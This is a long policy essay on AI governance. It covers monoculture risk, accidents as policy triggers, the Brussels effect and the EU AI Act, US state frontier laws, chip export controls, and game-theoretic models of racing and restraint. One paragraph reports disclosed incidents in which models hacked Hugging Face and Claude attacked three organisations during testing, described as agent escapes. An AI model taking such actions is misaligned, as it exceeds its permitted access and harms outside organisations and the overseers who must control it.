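Ross and colleagues then simulated markets with different shares of AI traders. Larger shares brought prices closer to the asset's true value when the traders had accurate information. But when every trader read the same false commentary, claiming that the asset was worth 25–30% less than it seemed, pricing errors in an all-AI market were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow bad instructions.

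Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are more sceptical about the harm. They argue that the analogy with farming, where planting only one type of crop raises the risk of total failure, isn't enough to condemn the use of a single algorithm. They doubt, for example, that sharing an algorithm makes people more likely to be rejected by every employer. Kim and colleagues found that about 20% of applicants got no interview from any of 20 simulated firms that used different models, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. But random choice is a poor comparison, because 20 careful human recruiters would also agree about many of the weakest applicants.

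If models from different companies share a weakness, shutting down one company wouldn't remove the weakness. A single developer is more likely to be decisive when only its model has the fault, for example after a bad update, and only for as long as it takes its customers to switch.

### Could one accident redirect policy?

People describe several nuclear power accidents as turning points. The evidence suggests they had large effects in some countries, mostly where policy was already close to changing.

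Gerarden notes that demand for solar panels in Japan rose after the government introduced a subsidy following the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. But the Japanese cabinet had already approved the subsidy bill on the morning of March 11, a few hours before the earthquake. The disaster probably helped the bill through parliament that August.

Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the reactors in 2010, then reversed that decision within months of the Fukushima accident and closed eight of them. The last three closed in 2023. In the United States, utilities had already lost interest in new reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which is often blamed for ending their construction. The utilities never finished any of the reactors they had ordered in the four years before the accident.

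Other countries reacted much less. China stopped approving new reactors after Fukushima, started again in 2012 and went on to build more than any other country. World nuclear output fell by about a tenth between 2010 and 2012 and recovered towards the end of the decade. Fukushima changed the course of nuclear power much more in Japan, which closed all its reactors and has reopened only some, than in the world as a whole.

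An AI accident would probably also have the most effect where officials had a law ready and needed only a little more support. Whether the accident was pivotal would then depend on how soon another would have had the same effect. If serious accidents of a given kind happen once every four years on average, preventing one would delay the resulting law by about four years, but if they happen once every 40 years, a single accident could determine policy for a generation.

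The cause of an accident could also affect the response. If one company's carelessness caused it, a government might restrict only that company, and its rivals would take over its customers. A mistake that several companies' models made at once would be a stronger argument for rules that covered them all.

### Seeing a tipping point in advance

Ecologists and climate scientists look for statistical signs that a system is close to tipping. As a lake or an ice sheet becomes less stable, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the simplest model, a fraction a of each disturbance remains after one period. The variance of the system is then proportional to:

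1/(1 − a²)

If the persistence a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. A researcher who sees both increasing might therefore suspect that a tipping point is near.

There is too little data on AI for this to work. Only 16 quarters have passed since ChatGPT's release. If the true value of a is 0.5, an estimate from 16 observations has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.42, so it can't distinguish a stable system from one about to tip. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 would take 288 quarters, or 72 years. Weekly data would accumulate faster but mostly reflect short-lived news and holidays. Adoption, spending and benchmark scores have also been rising steeply, and companies often change how they measure them. Either can raise the variance without any loss of stability.

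Some tipping points wouldn't produce these signs even with perfect data. In Granovetter's stalled riot, nothing happens until a second person joins, and then everyone does. In Arthur's model, A's lead moves up or down by one at random until it reaches ten, and it moves the same way at nine as at zero.

It would be more useful to measure the thresholds. For lock-in, that means finding out how large the leader's advantage is and how much a customer would lose by switching. If more people began using the leader's product even though they would prefer a rival's if it were equally popular, that would be a sign that lock-in had begun. For a race between companies, it means finding out which of them would release a risky product if a particular competitor did. For legislation, it means finding bills that are a few votes short of a majority, which an accident could turn into law.

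Good data of this kind is rare. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* attributes the difficulty of predicting when societies will change their norms to a lack of experimental data, and tests a threshold model in a large laboratory experiment. The researchers can set the rewards, so they know roughly where the threshold should be. AI companies, however, have good reasons to hide their thresholds or to exaggerate how readily they would follow a competitor.

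Even honest answers might not be precise enough. In the bell-curve version of the riot, the outcome changed completely when the standard deviation went from 12.2 to 12.3. An estimate based on a survey of 100 people from a much larger crowd would typically be off by about 0.9, nine times that difference. The survey could show that the crowd was close to a tipping point, but not whether the next broken window would start a riot.

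## Can one jurisdiction set the terms for the rest of the world?

Most laws apply only in the jurisdiction that passes them, so even a law prompted by a serious accident might leave AI elsewhere unchanged. A government can reach further by making rules that companies also follow abroad or that other governments copy, or by withholding something that foreigners need, such as chips. The European Union and California have relied mainly on rules, whereas the United States has used its control of supply against China.

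### Five conditions for the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set standards for companies worldwide. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can do this without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, listed five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet:

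1. Its market is so large that few global companies can afford to leave it.
2. Its regulators have the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away (an inelastic target). Consumers stay where they live, but capital can go elsewhere.
5. Companies find it impractical or unprofitable to behave differently in different markets (non-divisibility).

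Rules about AI products meet the fourth condition better than rules about data centres do. Europeans who want to use a chatbot can't easily move to avoid European law, but a company can build its data centre in another country. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries in *The Compute Coalition*. They estimated that a one-year delay would cost the American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, and move the United States from second to fifth place as a location. A country that made data centres slower to build would therefore probably drive many of them abroad.

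Bradford considers the fifth condition the most informative, because it explains why companies apply some rules everywhere and others only where they must. Suppose a company earns €100 million a year in Europe, and a new rule costs it €30 million. A separate version for other markets would cost €20 million. If selling the European version everywhere would lose it only €5 million elsewhere, the company will do so, and the rule will spread. If that would lose it €50 million instead, the company will pay for two versions. If the rule itself cost €120 million, the company would withdraw the product from Europe.

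Bradford distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies choose to apply a rule worldwide, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. The first can lead to the second, since companies that already follow European rules may lobby for the same rules at home. The difference affects how long the influence lasts. A company can drop a voluntary practice as soon as it stops being worthwhile, but a copied law stays in force until the government that adopted it repeals it, even if the EU has repealed the original.

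AI developers can separate their markets for some purposes but not others. For example, an EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists safeguards that developers might use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Cleaning the data changes the model for users everywhere, but a developer can apply an output filter in Europe alone.

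### What did the AI Act do outside Europe?

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's conditions to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They tentatively predicted both de facto and de jure effects for parts of it. The strongest candidates were "high-risk" systems, which they put at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They expected companies to sell EU-compliant medical devices and some EU-compliant worker-management systems outside the EU too, but thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They also saw a modest chance that companies would label AI-generated content worldwide, because removing the labels elsewhere might look dishonest.

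Nobody can yet test the main prediction, because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts will apply from August 2, 2028. The EU said it postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Siegmann and Anderljung had counted the EU's regulatory capacity as a strength, so one of the conditions they relied on failed.

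Some systems may escape the high-risk rules permanently. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market before the relevant date is subject to the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes a warning from Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, that a hiring system could stay outside it indefinitely. Companies update AI products often, so the size of this gap will depend on which updates regulators consider significant. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects instead that the rules demand too much of companies and that the EU delayed them without fixing this.

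The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received one because they had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some may only have had older models, for which the deadline is August 2027. Still,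 if so many companies hadn't complied in Europe, it is unlikely that most were applying the rules worldwide.

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 could show how far the Act reaches. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. The Act exempts some research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. If it does, it could have a large effect abroad, because developers test a new model before releasing it anywhere and can't easily use one testing procedure for Europe and another for everyone else.

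The Commission has less power over developers in practice than in law. In May 2026, after four or five meetings with Anthropic, it still had no access to Claude Mythos, although Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission has since gained its enforcement powers and added 38 people to its AI Office. It can also exclude a model from the European market, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. That threat is most credible while European customers can switch to a rival that complies.

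### Products withheld and laws copied

The best-known product missing from Europe in 2026 was Siri AI, Apple's new assistant. In June, Apple announced that it would not offer the assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU. The cause was the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, not the AI Act. According to Apple, as quoted in MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026), regulators would have required the company to give rival assistants almost unlimited access to people's devices, and they rejected its plan to launch at once and phase in more limited access over 18 months. The EU blamed Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

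ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reported that Apple launched Siri AI elsewhere in September, including in Britain but not in China. Apple kept selling iPhones in Europe without the new assistant, so it never had to choose between following the rule and losing its European customers. This weakens Bradford's first condition for AI features in general, since a company can stay in a market too valuable to leave and still withhold the feature in dispute. Siegmann and Anderljung were right about this law when they wrote that it might affect big technology companies' use of AI in Europe more than the AI Act would, but that much of it would probably not spread.

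Governments have copied European rules on privacy more clearly than those on AI. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), which is hostile to the trend, cites a study that found strong signs of countries outside Europe adopting European privacy standards. AI laws have followed the EU more loosely. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher. Japan's AI law, passed in 2025, includes no fines.

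Colorado came closer to the EU's approach, then moved away from it. Its 2024 law imposed duties on developers and users of high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

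### California and New York

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

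California's frontier AI law reshaped New York's RAISE Act. The version that New York legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders then used California's law as their framework, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). The final text, which Hochul signed in March 2026, has California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. But it departs from California's law by requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

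New York's legislature passed the first version of its AI safety law before California passed SB 53, so New York would probably have had a law without California. California's contribution was to make the two laws similar. Many of the largest developers had also published safety plans voluntarily, so even less depended on either state.

Disclosure rules spread more easily than most. Once a company publishes a safety plan for California, anyone in the world can read it. A company that must report to New York within three days gains little by waiting twelve more days to send California the same information, so the shorter deadline may become normal practice. But the laws let companies largely decide what their safety plans contain, so disclosure can expose a weak plan without making the company improve it. The penalties are also small. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per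 violation, whereas a developer with $50 billion in annual sales could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion.

### Could Washington overrule the states?

Congress can override state laws, but it hadn't done so for AI by the end of November 2026. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of lawsuits and lost money may discourage states from passing or keeping one. Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Federal pressure wasn't the only reason, because the state had postponed the law before Trump signed the order.

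In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, it would have required the largest developers to hire independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft defined catastrophic risk as harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, and large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue. New York's final law has the same figures. So federal law could have kept some of the states' approach even if the states had lost the power to enforce their own laws.

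The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on November 19 Trahan proposed turning this into a "floor", which would let stricter state laws stand. New York could then keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports even if federal law allowed 15 days.

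Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which makes a ban on stricter state laws less likely. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at about 60% in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Obernolte hadn't agreed to Trahan's changes either. If Congress and the president can't agree, the state laws will probably remain the main American rules for frontier developers, at least until the next presidential election.

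### Who can cut off the supply of chips?

Most advanced AI chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, so each of the three governments can interrupt production on its own. The US Commerce Department requires licences to export advanced chips. It also claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, and used that authority in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and since 2023 it has also required licences to export the best machines of the previous generation. Taiwan put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need permission to supply them.

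American policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the history up to 2025, and Lau and colleagues cover the later steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Commerce restricts exports to Huawei |
| October 2022 | Controls begin on all advanced chips with certain characteristics |
| October 2023 | Commerce tightens and widens these controls |
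| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| July 2025 | Washington lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts imports of the chip |
| December 2025 | Washington agrees to sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | Commerce issues a rule on chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, and blacklists the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed and six others |

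The H200 decision loosened the controls mostly on paper. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. According to TIME, Chinese customs officials had also blocked the chips at first. Members of both parties in Congress now want to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

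### How large is China's compute gap?

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling probably added about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% of the world total and a third of all AI compute in China. With smuggled chips included, China's share comes close to the estimate from customs records that about 10% of AI compute has ended up there.

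The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's researchers used two methods. In the first, they collected public allegations about chips that went missing outside China, then adjusted for false claims and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. In the second, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sold, which gave a median of 700,000.

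Much of the uncertainty comes from guessing how much smuggling goes undetected. Finding 150,000 smuggled chips would imply a total of 600,000 if investigators detect a quarter of them, or 1.5 million if they detect a tenth. Two sets of allegations, about employees of the server maker Supermicro and about Megaspeed, also account for nearly nine tenths of the computing power in the database of missing chips, and no court has yet established how much of it reached China. Trade statistics give some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

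Rented chips make the gap harder to measure. As of April 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power in other countries, subject to checks on the customer and the use. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on chips it couldn't legally import. The November 2026 rule is meant to close this loophole, but it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

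Huawei has not come close to filling the gap. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. If Nvidia's output grew sixfold in those two years, a fall to 1% would mean that Huawei's grew by only about half. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new computing power in China, but largely because official Nvidia sales had paused. The estimate that Nvidia still led Huawei in the Chinese market in 2025 seems to conflict with this, perhaps because it measures something other than computing power.

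### Did the controls cause the gap?

A low share of the world's compute doesn't prove that export controls work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU's share at less than 5%, even though American companies can sell chips there. Even without controls, China might have bought fewer chips than the United States, because its AI companies earn much less. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies have about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

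Smuggling prices are better evidence. In one case in Epoch AI's database, servers with a list price of about $50 million sold for $103 million in China. Buyers would be unlikely to pay double if they could get enough chips legally, so the controls have almost certainly reduced China's supply. Nobody knows by how much, but the 880,000 chips that Commerce approved give a rough idea. If each were about as powerful as an H100, they would have increased China's compute at the end of 2025 by over 40%.

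Supporters of export controls think the controls preserve the American lead in two ways. They deny China computing power, and while TSMC's factories are full, each chip that Nvidia doesn't make for China leaves capacity for an American or allied customer. Nvidia reallocated its H200 capacity in this way in March 2026. Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on China's AI progress.

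The main objection is that export controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry. A market-research firm argues this in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China*, and Huawei's work offers some support. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei developed a new way to link many chips together, which reaches almost half the speed of Nvidia's. It also found that Chinese hardware was catching up on several measures, but that leading Chinese developers had never relied mainly on it.

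The Washington think tank IFP replies that selling more American chips wouldn't stop this substitution, because Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips anyway. Events since July 2025 support that reply, because China restricted H20 sales when Washington allowed them again. But earlier American controls may have convinced Beijing that it couldn't depend on Nvidia, in which case lifting them would come too late to change its policy.

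The effect of substitution also depends on the product. Chinese engineers can design better chips but still need factories to make them in large numbers. IFP attributes Huawei's low output mainly to American and allied controls on chipmaking machines. If that is right, controls on machines limit the substitution that controls on chips encourage.

### What can each kind of leverage change?

Rules are best at changing how developers test, document and report on their models, and have had much less effect on when they first develop a capability. No European or state rule discussed here requires a developer to stop training a more capable model, and a company that finds a European rule too expensive can launch elsewhere first. The EU could be pivotal for safety practices if it successfully regulated pre-release testing, because companies would struggle to limit the change to Europe. So far it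 has mainly affected which products Europeans can use.

Chip controls can change how much AI a country trains and runs, and therefore who gains from it. They have done less to keep Chinese developers away from the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best public American model in late 2026, although China had about a tenth of the world's compute. Techniques and model outputs cross borders more easily than chips do. A chip shortage matters more for serving hundreds of millions of users or running many AI researchers than for training one good model.

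Leverage from chips can appear and disappear quickly. If the world's compute triples every year, a country that starts with 10% of it and gets no new chips will have about 3% after one year and 1% after two. But the exporting government has to keep enforcing the controls. If it resumed sales and the country could afford to buy, much of the gap could close within a few years. The United States was probably pivotal for China's chip supply from 2022 to 2024. Its influence has been less clear since Beijing began refusing chips that Washington would allow.

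Controls on chipmaking machines will probably remain effective for longer than controls on chips. A Chinese company can get around chip controls by renting chips in Malaysia, but a factory in China needs its lithography machines on site. To escape the machine controls, China would have to develop its own version of a machine that Nikon and Canon failed to develop. The Netherlands may therefore have more lasting influence over China's compute than the United States has through chip sales, as long as ASML has no rival and the Dutch government keeps refusing export licences.

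## Can one holdout defeat restraint by the others?

Export controls slow down a country that can't make its own chips. Slowing AI development everywhere would require restraint from companies and governments that already have the chips and could simply carry on. Many people doubt that such restraint could last, because a single capable developer might refuse to join. Their argument has four steps:

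1. Slowing down costs a developer money, market share or military strength.
2. At least one capable developer or country therefore declines to slow down.
3. By carrying on, it gains enough to pull ahead.
4. The others give up their restraint or fall behind for good.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, apply similar reasoning to governments. They think regulation is unlikely to stop AI from making the world economy grow many times faster than it does today. AI that could replace most human labour might raise output by orders of magnitude and bring an overwhelming military advantage, so governments would have strong reasons to allow it. Enforcement would also get harder over time. They cite estimates from computer vision that better software halves the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a training run would need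 between 23 and 256 times less computing power after six years, so inspectors would have to watch many more places.

Each step of the holdout argument depends on an assumption that could be false. A developer is worse off for slowing down only if it loses more by being late than it gains in safety. A holdout needs enough chips and staff to continue, and the others must be unable to stop it or buy it off. To pull ahead, it must also keep its discoveries from rivals that have usually been only months behind. The others must also prefer racing to coming second.

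Whether one holdout can defeat restraint also depends on how long the restraint is supposed to last. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, and mainly doubt that it could delay them for several decades. A holdout that would defeat a permanent ban might be too far behind to defeat a one-year delay.

### A race with one winner

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

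Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds a risk of ε whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = µ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

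The formulas for all three levels of information give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because teams can see when taking risks would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting safety. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. When e is 1, a leader ahead by 1 can maintain full safety, but a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

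Adding competitors can reduce the danger. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the danger falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The same model can be used to test the holdout argument. Suppose that, of the five teams that know nobody's capability and face a 60% danger, four commit to full safety and the fifth does whatever is best for itself. The fifth would cut its safety to 0.7, which raises its chance of winning from 20% to 35%, and the danger would be 0.35 × 0.3, or about 10%. So the other four still prevent most of the danger, as long as they keep their commitment. But each of them would gain by cutting its own safety, and if all five keep responding to one another, the danger returns to 60%.

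One careful team among four reckless ones reduces the danger far less. If it chooses full safety while the others stay at a safety level of 0.4, it wins about 3% of the time, so the danger falls only from 60% to 58%.

### When every laboratory adds to the danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that every laboratory's research adds to the risk of a disaster that would destroy them all. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Three laboratories choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but the losers still keep something. A one-year head start multiplies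 a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

| Situation | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't affect who gets the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for all three | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories race | 28 months | 53% |
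| Four or five laboratories race | 15 months | 81% |

A racing laboratory would delay another month only if doing so reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, 0.25 points would be enough. Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 from the prize.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project and assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research. He then sets the effect of speed on the prize at the level that would lead them to spend that much. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not how strong it is. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and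 the prize explains an average of 44% of the difference, down from 65% in the main case.

If one laboratory slows to the coordinated pace, its two rivals cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule achieves. Gan doesn't report the opposite case, in which two laboratories slow down and one holds out. By a rough calculation from the paper's formulas, the risk would be about 39% if the holdout carried on as before, so the other two would still achieve about half of the possible reduction. But the holdout would arrive more than four years before them and have about a 96% chance of winning the market.

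Restraint is easier to sustain when competitors share the gains. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with five uninformed teams, halving the enmity between teams from 1 to 0.5 lowers the danger from 60% to 20%, because losing to a rival is no longer so bad. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every discovery immediately choose the same pace they would if they coordinated, even without a rule, because none can get ahead. Real laboratories publish late and keep some findings secret. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read whatever the laboratories publish.

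It also matters who bears the risk, because a developer that expects to bear the harm from its own accident needs less persuading to be safe than one whose accident would mostly hurt others. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) describe a race game in which unsafe choices endanger only the winner's own earnings. In an evolutionary model of the two-player game, when the maximum risk of losing everything is 10%, the most common strategy is to be unsafe always. At 60% it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it is to start safe and then copy. However, an experiment with human players found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% conditions.

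### Can rivals hold each other back?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model and in Gan's, each team or laboratory chooses a level of safety or speed once and keeps to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is beyond it, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms race when they develop at full speed and pace when they stay level with the threshold. When pacing, a firm that is ahead may wait for the other to catch up.

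Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If the danger beyond the threshold is constant, their results imply three outcomes:

- **Below 5% a year**, lasting restraint fails, because either firm gains by racing whatever the other does.
- **Between 5% and 10% a year**, both racing and pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
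- **Above 10% a year**, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The holdout argument is right when the danger is low. When the danger is in the middle range, a firm may race only because it expects its rival to, and a credible promise could change what both do. For that to work, the firms have to agree roughly on how dangerous AI is. A firm that puts the danger at 2% a year may hold out against one that puts it at 12%, even if both act in good faith.

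Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that hides its progress can build up a lead before its rival can respond. In the same example, with future profits discounted at 15% a year, firms facing a 7% danger could sustain pacing as long as hidden progress was discovered within about 4.7 years. If the danger were 5.5%, it would have to be discovered within about one year.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh recommend transparency. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams can't respond to one another over time. Those teams use information to judge when a gamble is worthwhile, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms use it to detect when a rival has broken the truce. Outside inspectors could perhaps provide only the useful information by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how capable its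 models are.

### Did restraint hold in earlier cases?

Earlier attempts to restrain a technology differed in how much a defector could gain, how easily others could detect defection and how many actors could defect.

| Technology | Gain to a defector | Ease of detection | Capable actors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English textile machinery, 1780s–1840s | Large | Low | Many | The bans failed |
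| Human reproductive cloning | Small | Fairly high after a birth | Perhaps dozens of laboratories | No confirmed case |
| Genetically modified crops | Moderate | High | Many countries | Restraint lasted in Europe but not worldwide |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large for some states | Fairly high | Perhaps a few dozen states | Nine countries have them |

England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. Smugglers still took out machines, blueprints and workers until Parliament repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu use this as evidence against the effectiveness of regulation. But England was trying to keep a technology to itself while using it as fast as possible, so the case is better evidence about export controls than about an agreement to slow down.

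Dozens of countries have banned human cloning since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, but the United States has no federal ban. A country that allowed cloning would gain little, since a cloned child would give it no economic or military advantage. Embryo gene editing, a related practice, did have a holdout in the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. Other scientists condemned the experiment, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and there was no rush to copy it.

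The European Union's restraint on genetically modified crops has lasted, but it has had little effect elsewhere. American farmers began planting the crops widely in 1996, and Brazil and Argentina later did the same. The EU still grows almost none, although it imports modified soya for animal feed. Other countries' higher output didn't force European farmers to plant them too, partly because European governments protect their farmers from foreign competition. A country could similarly restrict its own use of AI for decades without changing how fast AI improves.

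Nuclear weapons are the closest match to advanced AI in military value. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which hasn't stopped weapons from spreading but may have limited the spread a great deal. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. Japan and South Korea could have responded by building their own weapons but relied on American protection instead. South Africa dismantled the weapons it had built.

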